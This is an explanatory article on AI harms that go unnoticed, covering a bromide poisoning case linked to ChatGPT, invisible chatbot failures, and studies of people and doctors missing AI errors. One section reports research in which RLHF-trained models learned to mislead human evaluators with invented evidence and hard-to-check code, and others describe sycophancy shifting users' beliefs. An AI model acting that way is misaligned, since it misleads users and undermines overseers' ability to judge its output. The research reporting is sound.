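# AI harms that users cannot see at the time

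## How an AI error can do harm that nobody notices at the time

Unseen harm is harm from an AI output that neither the user nor the provider (the company that runs the AI system) recognises at the time of the output. A chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine does no harm until the user takes the medicine, which may be weeks later. Code from an AI coding tool can run well for a year with a security hole in it. A person who brings every hard decision to a chatbot may slowly get worse at deciding alone. In all of these cases, the conversations can look ordinary to both the user and the provider. The public learns about AI failures mostly from people who noticed one and told somebody, so the amount of unseen harm is hard to establish and open to dispute.

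### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) traces a man's hospital admission back to a chatbot's answer. The man, who was 60 and had no psychiatric history, came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He mentioned no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but blood tests showed a chloride level well above the normal range, and other results did not fit a true excess of chloride. Over the next day he grew more paranoid and began to hallucinate. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

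Working with a poison control service, they concluded that the most likely cause was bromide, which is chemically similar to chloride and shows up as chloride on a common laboratory test. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was familiar a century ago, when many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide salts. It became much rarer after the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated that use between 1975 and 1989. A specialised test eventually found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre in the man's blood, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

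Once the patient was well enough, he explained that he had read about the bad effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that the literature dealt only with cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online, after consulting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, where he had read that bromide can take the place of chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable at a check-in two weeks after he left.

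The doctors never had the conversation log, so nobody knows what ChatGPT wrote. They inferred from the timeline that the man had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspect that the swap he read about was meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what he typed or how he read the reply. Press retellings are more definite, with Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reporting that the chatbot suggested the swap. That may be true, but he may also have asked a chemistry question, got an answer that was correct for cleaning products, and applied it to food on his own. In that case it is less obvious that the output was wrong, though leaving out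 an obvious danger may still count as a failure.

### From the error to the count

An AI system's error goes through seven steps before it appears in anyone's statistics: the wrong output, the user's acceptance of it, an action, an injury, recognition, attribution and a report. Recognition means that someone realises, at any point, that an AI output was wrong or did harm. Attribution means linking a harm to the output that contributed to it. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone may read that a chatbot's dietary tip was bad advice but never connect it with their illness last spring. If the process stops after the injury, the harm will be missing from any failure count, meaning a tally of AI failures or harms drawn from user reports, provider records, incident databases or official notifications.

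| Step | The user | The provider | Doctors and other third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Reads it, but asked because they did not know the answer | Holds the text, usually with nothing to mark it as wrong | See nothing |
| Acceptance | Has the feeling of having got an answer | Sees a thank-you, or silence | See nothing |
| Action | Knows what they did | Sees nothing unless the user comes back and mentions it | Usually see nothing |
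| Injury | Feels it, often without knowing the cause | Sees nothing | See it if the person seeks help |
| Recognition | Needs a reason to doubt the old answer | Needs a reason to reread the old conversation | Need to hear that there was a conversation |
| Attribution | Has to remember what the answer was | Has the conversation without the injury | Have the injury without the conversation |
| Report | May not know that anywhere accepts one | Depends on a complaint | Often have no duty to make one |

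The user is the only party present from beginning to end, but is often badly placed to notice that something is wrong. A confident wrong reply looks just like a confident right one to someone who does not know the answer. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses the term "the confidence trap" for cases where the AI system gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The paper classes this as one type of invisible failure, meaning a conversation that went wrong without any overt sign from the user. An invisible failure is not always an unseen harm, because the user may have noticed the problem and just left, and many invisible failures hurt nobody.

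The man would not have noticed the bromide by its taste either. An 1871 medical note, *Bromide of Sodium*, recommended the compound for epilepsy partly because it tastes very much like common salt and can replace it on bread, butter and eggs. When he fell ill, he correctly suspected poison, but by then the bromide had impaired the judgment he needed to find its source, and he blamed the neighbour.

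OpenAI presumably had the conversation on its servers for a while, but it had no way of knowing what the man was putting on his food. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, studied roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They acknowledged that transcripts told them little about how people acted afterwards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) add in *Who's in Charge?* that someone may act on Claude's guidance, regret it, and never return to the conversation to say so, so they treat the harm they could detect as probably a lower bound.

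Providers publish failure rates, sometimes to four decimal places. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy. To get such figures, OpenAI took real conversations with the identifying details removed, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. This is a useful check on what a model writes, but it doesn't measure what readers do next. A reply that correctly lists bromide among the substitutes for chloride would probably break no content policy.

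Reading conversations more closely is of limited help in finding these harms. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a way to detect psychological risk factors in chatbot replies, but cautions that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual user. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) studied conversations donated by users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, and its analysis did not cover harms that people never mentioned in their chats.

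A doctor starts with the harm and works back to its cause. Eichenberger and colleagues could examine the patient, test his blood and eventually hear his story. To treat him, they needed to find the bromide, but they didn't need to know who or what had suggested it. If he had not mentioned ChatGPT, his case would have looked like any other case of bromism, such as the recent ones that doctors have traced to dietary supplements and sedatives.

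The same split exists well beyond medicine. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out that the companies that host models and build applications on them hold the information about use, while information about effects has to come from incident reports, surveys of affected people, and social or economic statistics. They want governments to link the two, because a causal claim about AI's effects needs both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still sorts the available data the same way. Linking the two kinds of data is difficult because users expect their conversations to stay private and companies have commercial reasons not to share usage figures. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, notes that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful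 incidents with medicines and medical devices but have no comparable requirement for chatbots.

The bromide case entered the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws mainly on news stories, because some doctors chose to write it up. The entry, *Incident 1166*, is dated 5 August 2025, the day the case report came out. The database's editors place the hospital stay in 2024, though the doctors did not specify the dates. A tally of incidents by year would therefore count this one under 2025, although the man fell ill at least seven months before the report came out.

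### Three kinds of unseen harm

In the bromide case, the AI made a single error, and the user was injured after later acting on it. An investigator with the log could probably identify the sentence that led to the injury. Bad advice about a drug dose, a court deadline or a pension can cause harm in much the same way.

An AI error can also remain in something the user keeps. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI tool for a web form that stores customers' addresses. She types in an address, sees that the form has saved it, and puts the page online. The form also lets anyone who enters the right string of characters read every address in the database. No harm occurs until somebody finds the flaw, perhaps years later, and the people harmed are customers who never spoke to an AI system. Errors in documents can also persist, as when colleagues copy a wrong figure from an AI-drafted report into later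 reports. Because the code or document still exists, an expert can find the flaw before it hurts anyone, without seeing the conversation. It is harder to show that an AI system introduced the flaw, because finished code and documents often carry no record of who or what wrote each part.

A gradual change in the user's opinions, judgment or skill is the hardest harm to identify. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions compound. A person who acts on slightly false beliefs, or on values that are not quite their own, ends up in circumstances that reflect those distortions, and may not realise it. There may be no single reply that anyone would call wrong, so even an investigator with every transcript could not identify when the failure happened. Attribution has to rest on other evidence, such as a comparison between people who relied on AI and similar people who did not.

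People can also disagree about whether a gradual change is a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars and gains GPS. They would count this as disempowerment only if the lost skill were integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what one values, or acting on it. Someone who values the skill for its own sake, or worries about satellites failing, might still consider the loss a harm.

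### What a low count can mean

A count of AI harms depends both on how many occur and on how many of them somebody recognises, attributes and reports. A count of zero for some type of bad dietary advice over a year could mean that chatbots hardly ever gave the advice, or that users ignored it. It could also mean that several hundred people followed it, felt tired and sick for a month, and blamed a virus. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists treating missing data as absence of harm among the basic problems with raw incident counts.

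Their worked example shows how badly a low number can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Only six of the twelve describe individual people, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other six, which are safety tests and composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The 2024 figure was probably tiny because the database then held no entry of that sort. The harm itself is unlikely to have grown five-thousand-fold in a year.

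Some harms are also much more likely than others to reach a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built on news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. The bromide case involved a bizarre illness, a distinctive blood test, a patient who recovered and talked, and doctors who wanted to publish. Without any one of these, it might well have remained unknown. A low count of similar cases could mean that many are hidden or that the harm really is rare, and Reiter reads the limited health evidence as suggesting that chatbots are usually safe. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how many harms would have come to light had they occurred, which the count itself does not provide.

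### Harm compared with what?

Even a perfect count of harms would not show how much harm AI adds, because without a chatbot people would have used a search engine, asked a human adviser, or gone without help. Excess harm is the harm with AI minus the harm that would have occurred under that baseline, and it is negative when AI does less harm than the alternative.

How much of the man's sodium bromide poisoning counts as excess harm depends on which alternative ChatGPT is compared with. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned the compound to a patient looking for a salt substitute, so compared with a visit to the doctor, all of the harm is excess. But he may never have planned to see a doctor. He had already decided to give up chloride, and sodium bromide was for sale online. A search engine might have led him to a page about its toxicity,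 or to a chemistry page much like the answer he seems to have got from ChatGPT.

Chat logs rarely show whether an AI's advice left someone worse off than the help they would otherwise have had. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead of Claude. Some users did tell Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and for them a doctor's advice is the wrong comparison. Reiter thinks that people who now get their health information from TikTok would probably be safer if they switched to a chatbot.

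## Four views of how much unseen harm matters

Researchers who agree that some harm goes unseen disagree about how much it matters, and their views fall into four groups. Few people hold only one of these views, and several researchers state theirs in a few lines at the end of a study on a narrower topic.

### Failure counts miss most of the harm

Companies mostly monitor their AI products through completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, and some unhappy users complain or correct the AI. Potts and Sudhof argue that these signals are far too weak to rely on, since only 12% of the failures in the conversations they studied were plainly visible. They don't expect better models to solve this. Newer models fail much less often, but most of their remaining failures are still invisible. Programmers can test code and tend to object when it breaks, but in fields where users complain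 less, Potts and Sudhof worry that mistakes are happening without anyone identifying them.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, has the same worry about patients. His group searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness and found 38 whose condition seemed to have worsened through chatbot use. He calls them "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, because the search could find only cases that staff had described in their notes.

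Georgia Tech's *Vibe Security Radar*, a running tally of security flaws introduced by AI coding tools, calls its numbers "a strict lower bound". It counts a flaw only if someone has publicly disclosed it and published a fix, and if the AI tool left its signature in the code's history. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimated the real number at five to ten times the tally, extrapolating from projects whose authors had removed most of the signatures.

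As an argument, the view looks like this:

1. A harm enters a failure count only if someone recognises it, attributes it to an AI output and reports it.
2. Most failures give nobody a reason to start on those steps.
3. A failure that nobody notices does about as much damage, on average, as one that somebody notices.
4. Therefore, failure counts miss most of the harm.

These researchers offer evidence for the first two premises and hardly any for the third. The third may even understate the harm. Someone who spots a wrong dose doesn't take it, so the errors that hurt people could mostly be the ones they missed. On the other hand, an unnoticed failure can be as minor as a poem in slightly the wrong tone, and people are more likely to look for the cause of a grave injury than of a small one. A count of cases is also a lower bound only if the cases are real. Østergaard's group stresses that its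 study does not document a direct causal link, so some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway.

### Only excess harm matters

Reiter cites the same 38 Danish patients but is much less alarmed by them. They make up less than 0.1% of the people who used the psychiatric service over the period, and he believes giving up on health chatbots would be a mistake. He thinks developers should be able to make chatbots less misleading over time, whereas misinformation is inherent to social media because anyone can post almost anything there.

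The general argument is that every source people would use instead of a chatbot is sometimes wrong, and its errors can go unseen too. Nobody records how often forum posts or relatives mislead people. A decision to ban, restrict or recommend a chatbot changes only the harm beyond what those other sources would cause, so the total amount of unseen AI harm, however large, is not by itself a reason to act.

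Suppose 1,000 people have a question about a medicine. If they all asked a chatbot, wrong answers that nobody notices would harm 30 of them, compared with 50 if they all used a search engine. The 30 injuries are real, but the chatbot's excess harm is minus 20, because 20 more people would be injured without it.

This reasoning is strongest where professionals are scarce. For someone a day's travel from the nearest doctor, the alternative to a chatbot may be a guess. A chatbot could prevent more harm than it causes for that person, even with an error rate that would be a scandal in a teaching hospital. The harm from going without help is also very hard to see, because when an infection goes untreated, there is no bad advice to find.

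Østergaard compares the chatbot with a trained psychotherapist and is "fundamentally sceptical" about replacing one with the other, while Reiter compares it with TikTok. Both could be right about different people. Subtracting one total from another also hides who gets hurt. Some of the 30 people in the example might have been fine with a search engine, and a better average doesn't help them. Reiter would probably reject the word "only". He wants governments to make companies report safety problems with their chatbots, and would like more studies of health records like the Danish one.

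### The gravest harm is slow change in people

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them, without their realising it, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or the person, short of time, might ask it to draft their public comment and submit one that does not reflect their position, even though they still know the facts and care about the forest. It seems unlikely that anyone would file an incident report about any of these harms.

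The case for calling such harm the gravest is that it compounds. People bring the same kinds of personal decision to an AI system again and again, and each answer may shift their beliefs or priorities a little. They may see nothing wrong because they judge the results by those shifted beliefs and priorities. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. If companies train their models on that kind of approval, they may be encouraging potentially disempowering behaviour.

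Unseen harm can occur without anyone intending it. Anthropic describes people voluntarily ceding their judgment while Claude goes along instead of redirecting them. The company also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss a pattern that develops over months.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar idea to whole societies. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI systems outcompete people in one role after another in the economy and in culture. As people stop mattering to how the economy and culture run, they lose the ability to keep either in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that their human members don't really hold, important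 work drifts away from human values even though humans still approve it. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2019 warning by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure". The usual statistics could therefore improve for years during a slow catastrophe of this kind.

If this is right, the harm is worse than a bad answer or a security hole because it damages the judgment people would need to notice and correct it. A programmer can patch a security hole, but it is much less clear how to restore a habit of thinking for oneself or a society's influence over its own economy.

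The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the shifts build up, since small influences in random directions would tend to cancel out. Anthropic's account suggests why they might not. The most common mechanism behind distorted beliefs was sycophancy, in which the AI agrees with whatever the user already thinks. This pushes each user steadily in one direction, but the direction differs between users, so a survey of average opinion could show no change. The scenario for whole societies needs further assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. People might instead notice this happening and slow AI progress down.

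### Experiments and stress tests overstate harm in ordinary use

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found in experiments that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, don't dispute that AI can persuade people who sit down for an argument, but they doubt that this happens much in ordinary life.

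On one view, persuasion has two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Participants in a typical experiment always receive it, because the researchers pay them to have the conversation. Ordinary users seldom raise any given political topic, and a passing remark in a chat about something else is a weak substitute for a sustained argument. In the field experiment that Velez and colleagues ran, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions roughly a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to bring up politics more often or argue harder, which users and outside auditors would be more likely to notice.

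Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large effects outside the laboratory and found none. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. Election results have too many causes for this to prove much, and advertising differs from conversation. But if AI persuasion were as powerful in campaigns as it is in experiments, some evidence of it should have appeared by now. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks a similar conclusion is probably true, and finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

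Researchers at Microsoft make a comparable point about office work. They built a benchmark in which AI models introduced errors into documents over long chains of edits, and published a follow-up when the results attracted attention. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and only a simplified set of tools. Many of the systems that businesses use add verification steps, specialised software and human oversight. Errors in the benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how often customers end up with ruined spreadsheets.

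Harm in ordinary use depends on how often people encounter bad output, how often checks catch it, and how much damage the uncaught output does. Experiments and stress tests deliberately make bad output more frequent and less likely to be caught, so multiplying their results by the number of AI users will exaggerate the harm.

The Microsoft researchers' argument depends most on how many errors the extra checks catch, but they give no figures for this. Velez and colleagues caution that the effect they found was small but could matter in a close election, and that a determined company might do more than they did. The point about attention also applies poorly to personal advice, because a person who asks Claude whether to leave their husband is already giving it their attention.

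### Which views can be true together

Most pairs of these views are compatible. A count of failures could miss nine-tenths of the harm from health chatbots even if the chatbots did less harm than the websites they replaced. Most failures could both go unnoticed, as Potts and Sudhof hold, and have no consequences, as the argument from ordinary use would suggest.

Someone worried about slow change in people will agree that failure counts are too low, but won't expect better counting to help much. Zhao's team is building software to recognise AI-written code that carries no signature, and Østergaard expects doctors to identify many more cases. Both hope to find particular flaws or patients, but if the harm is a gradual loss of judgment, there may be no particular case to find.

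The sharpest conflict seems to be between Sharma and colleagues, who think weak influences compound, and Velez and colleagues, who found no clear sign that the effect grew over eight weeks. But Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment in which a chatbot tried to slip in an opinion about economic policy that the user had not asked for, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied people who wanted to be told what to do. People could become more dependent on advice they seek out even if covert persuasion fails.

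Slow change conflicts in a less obvious way with the idea that only excess harm counts, because it can alter the baseline used to measure the excess. After five years of relying on a chatbot, someone may have lost the habit of comparing sources and would use a search engine badly. The chatbot does little harm, or even some good, compared with what this person could manage without it today, but it may have done a lot of harm compared with what they could have managed had they never relied on it.

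### The questions that divide them

- Do users notice when an AI output is wrong? The case against failure counts requires them to miss most failures. The case from ordinary use requires them, or the checks around the AI system, to catch the serious ones in time.
- Do unnoticed errors injure anyone? Even a perfect measure of how many failures go unnoticed would leave this open, because a failure can cost somebody a kidney or nothing at all.
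- Do small influences add up? If they fade or cancel out, slow change is a minor problem. If they compound, a study that lasts a few weeks could miss most of the effect.
- Compared with what? The same chatbot may do less harm than TikTok and more than a doctor, so the answer depends on whom people would otherwise have asked, and on how often that source would have misled them.
- Can anyone count the harm? People who believe that most of it is hidden need some way to find it, or at least to estimate its size. Without one, they can explain any low count as proof of how well the harm is hidden, and nobody could ever show them to be wrong.

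## How often users notice that an AI answer has failed

The case against failure counts depends on users missing most failures. Potts and Sudhof found that only 12% of failures are plainly visible, but users probably noticed some of the other 88% too, since someone who notices a bad answer may just close the window without saying so. Experiments in which researchers show people answers with known errors are better evidence, and they suggest that both laypeople and doctors fail to catch many errors.

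### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof took their conversations from WildChat, a public collection of just over a million chats. Users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept only the English chats, removed those with immediate refusals, explicit material or attempts to bypass the chatbot's safeguards, and selected 100,000 of the rest at random.

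Judging a single chat properly could take a person hours of research, so Potts and Sudhof had AI models label the chats in two stages. Three models first checked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report on those signals, without the conversation, and decided whether the chatbot had failed and whether the failure was visible. The researchers preferred this method because Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the final labels, compared with 86% when they worked straight from the transcripts.

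Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557 of the conversations. The failure was visible in 7,632 of these (12%), because the user corrected the chatbot, repeated the request or got annoyed. It was invisible in 49,368 (79%). The other 5,557 (9%) were mixed, meaning the user reacted to one problem but not to another.

The most common type of invisible failure was "the walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the chatbot has not fully dealt with the request. In "the silent mismatch", which was also very common, the chatbot gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. For example, someone who wants to know whether to repair a boiler gets a clear explanation of how boilers work. These two types and the confidence trap each occurred more often than all the visible failures together. In rarer types, the chatbot wandered off the subject, contradicted itself without admitting it,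 repeated the same reply despite corrections, or only partly fixed a mistake. Only ten failed conversations fitted none of these types.

Of the three common types, only the confidence trap requires the user to believe something false. After a walkaway, the user may know that the answer was useless.

### What a user's silence can mean

Potts and Sudhof instructed the labelling model to count a failure as invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it". Someone reading a chat log can't tell whether a user who didn't react missed the failure or noticed it.

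Most of the users also had no chance to react within the conversation, because about 63% of the chats consist of one message and one reply. In conversations with several turns, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. These figures imply that one-message chats account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof deny this. Roughly 37,000 of the conversations were longer. Even if all of those had failed, only half, or 18,500, would be invisible failures, which leaves more than 30,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures in one-message chats.

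The 50% figure is therefore a better starting point than the 79%, but it probably errs in the opposite direction. People who spot a mistake have a reason to write again, so the longer conversations are likely to contain a disproportionate number of noticed failures.

The labels are less reliable than the 94% agreement suggests. Two models that read the same report tend to reach the same verdict even if the report is wrong. They agreed much less about the conversations themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.49 on whether the chatbot had made a factual error, compared with 0.84 on the final label. Potts and Sudhof read many transcripts by hand to develop their categories, but their published agreement figures compare AI models with each other. They also didn't try to measure harm, so exceeding a word limit and giving a wrong dose can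 both count as failures.

To test whether the pattern was a product of old models, they had four newer models answer 2,000 one-message prompts from the collection, two from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1). The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user read the new replies, so nobody could have objected to them. The high share of invisible failures was therefore close to inevitable, and it is very little evidence about whether people notice the mistakes of newer models.

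The fall in the failure rate is more informative. If users noticed the same share of failures as before, the number of unnoticed failures would have fallen by about three quarters. But Opus 4.6 was labelling its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the labelling may have worked well on the old chats partly because the labelling models were so much better than the models they judged. If Opus 4.6 could not detect an error in its own answer, it would have labelled that answer a success.

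### Whether people can tell a wrong answer from a right one

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, directly tested whether people recognize inaccurate AI answers. They collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers sorted them into accurate and inaccurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each.

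In one experiment, participants read ten medical questions with answers and judged whether each answer was valid, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They accepted 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. When they imagined being the patient, they were nearly as inclined to follow the inaccurate AI answers (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the accurate ones (4.00).

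Another group tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer and did no better than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the last experiment, the researchers told participants, sometimes falsely, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor with AI help. These labels mostly made little difference, although people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

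The 87% figure overstates how often people accepted clear errors. An answer counted as inaccurate even if three of the physicians rated its accuracy as "maybe" and the fourth approved it, so some participants may have accepted advice that was merely debatable. The participants also weren't ill, and they couldn't ask a follow-up question. They said they would be fairly likely to look for more information after an inaccurate answer (3.88 out of five), which might have exposed the error later. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it isn't obvious why a layperson would be better at spotting the ones that remain.

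People may check even less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or a small app. In those conversations, users were more likely to spell out their goal and the format they wanted. But they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check a fact and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

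These differences are small, and there are innocent explanations for them. Anthropic suggests that a polished result may make further questions seem unnecessary, but also that facts may matter less in tasks such as designing a web page, or that users may test the result somewhere else. Running a program to see whether it crashes is a better check than asking Claude whether it is sure. The researchers didn't assess how many of the artifacts contained mistakes, so the figures measure how often people visibly check, not how often they miss a mistake.

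### Doctors who receive faulty advice

Professionals have a better idea of what a right answer looks like, and several recent trials show how far this protects them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

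In 48 cases, however, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases and gave it up in 17. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources backed CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to back it.

The numbers are small, and doctors who were already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously. Still, citations are supposed to help people catch errors, and here the doctors who thought they had found support were the ones who usually went wrong. Unlike most chatbot users, the doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they could see that the two differed. Someone who asks a chatbot because they don't know the answer has nothing to compare the reply with.

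AI errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a short course in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases after 20 hours of training in AI. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in one group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the comparison can't show whether it helped.

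Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by an AI system, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit them before "sending". Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Any error they left in would have reached the patient with a doctor's apparent approval, giving the patient even less reason to doubt it.

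Pathologists did much better in a trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did worse because they had adopted the AI's error.

Pathologists' ability to look at the tissue themselves is not enough to explain this. Radiologists can look at the scan, but wrong AI suggestions still misled them in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly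 when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

Experience clearly helped, but none of these percentages measures how often doctors miss AI errors in practice. The AI was wrong in 30% of those 40 mammograms and in about 2% of the lung observations. Doctors who encounter an AI error once a month may be less alert than either group, or they may take more care because the patient is real.

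### Why training on approval could make errors harder to spot

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, the developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. A chatbot can earn higher ratings by being right more often, but if the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, it can also do so by being more convincing. The errors that survive training will then tend to be the ones people don't notice.

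Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to show this happening with small models of the time. They paid people to judge answers to questions about a long passage, allowing three minutes for each, and computer programs, allowing ten. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers about the passages that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

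The evaluators spent at least as long on each item as before, but the models' failures had changed. The models invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for a wrong answer, where the untrained version might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. Their programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on a few quick tests, which faulty programs often passed.

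Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem in the code behind this experiment, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). During training, the software cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to 86–88% of the questions. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the passages. Training could therefore reward answers for sounding right, but hardly ever for accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the tendency to gain approval at the expense of accuracy disappeared.

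They did not repeat the test with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut short roughly 30% of its task descriptions. The original paper's lead author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did have the whole passage, and they accepted more wrong answers after the training. So the experiment still shows what a model can learn when its training can't distinguish true answers from persuasive ones. It is a poor guide to how much of this happens in ordinary training, where correct answers usually earn some reward.

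Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. A developer can give annotators the source text and enough time to check an answer against it. Users mostly rate an answer when they get it, before they can know how it will turn out. Sharma and colleagues also found that users are more likely to approve of conversations that could distort their judgment. The man with bromide poisoning could have given ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up on the day he read it, months before following it put him in hospital.

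## Why reports favour errors that users are able to recognise

People notice some kinds of AI error much more readily than others. A programmer can hardly miss a crash, while a wrong drug dose looks like any other number to a patient. A count of reports can therefore mislead about which errors are most common and whether they are becoming rarer, as well as about the total. If people missed every kind of error equally often, the count would still be too low, but it would be a fair guide to proportions and trends.

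### How errors turn into reports

For each type of error, c, a simple model gives the expected number of reports:

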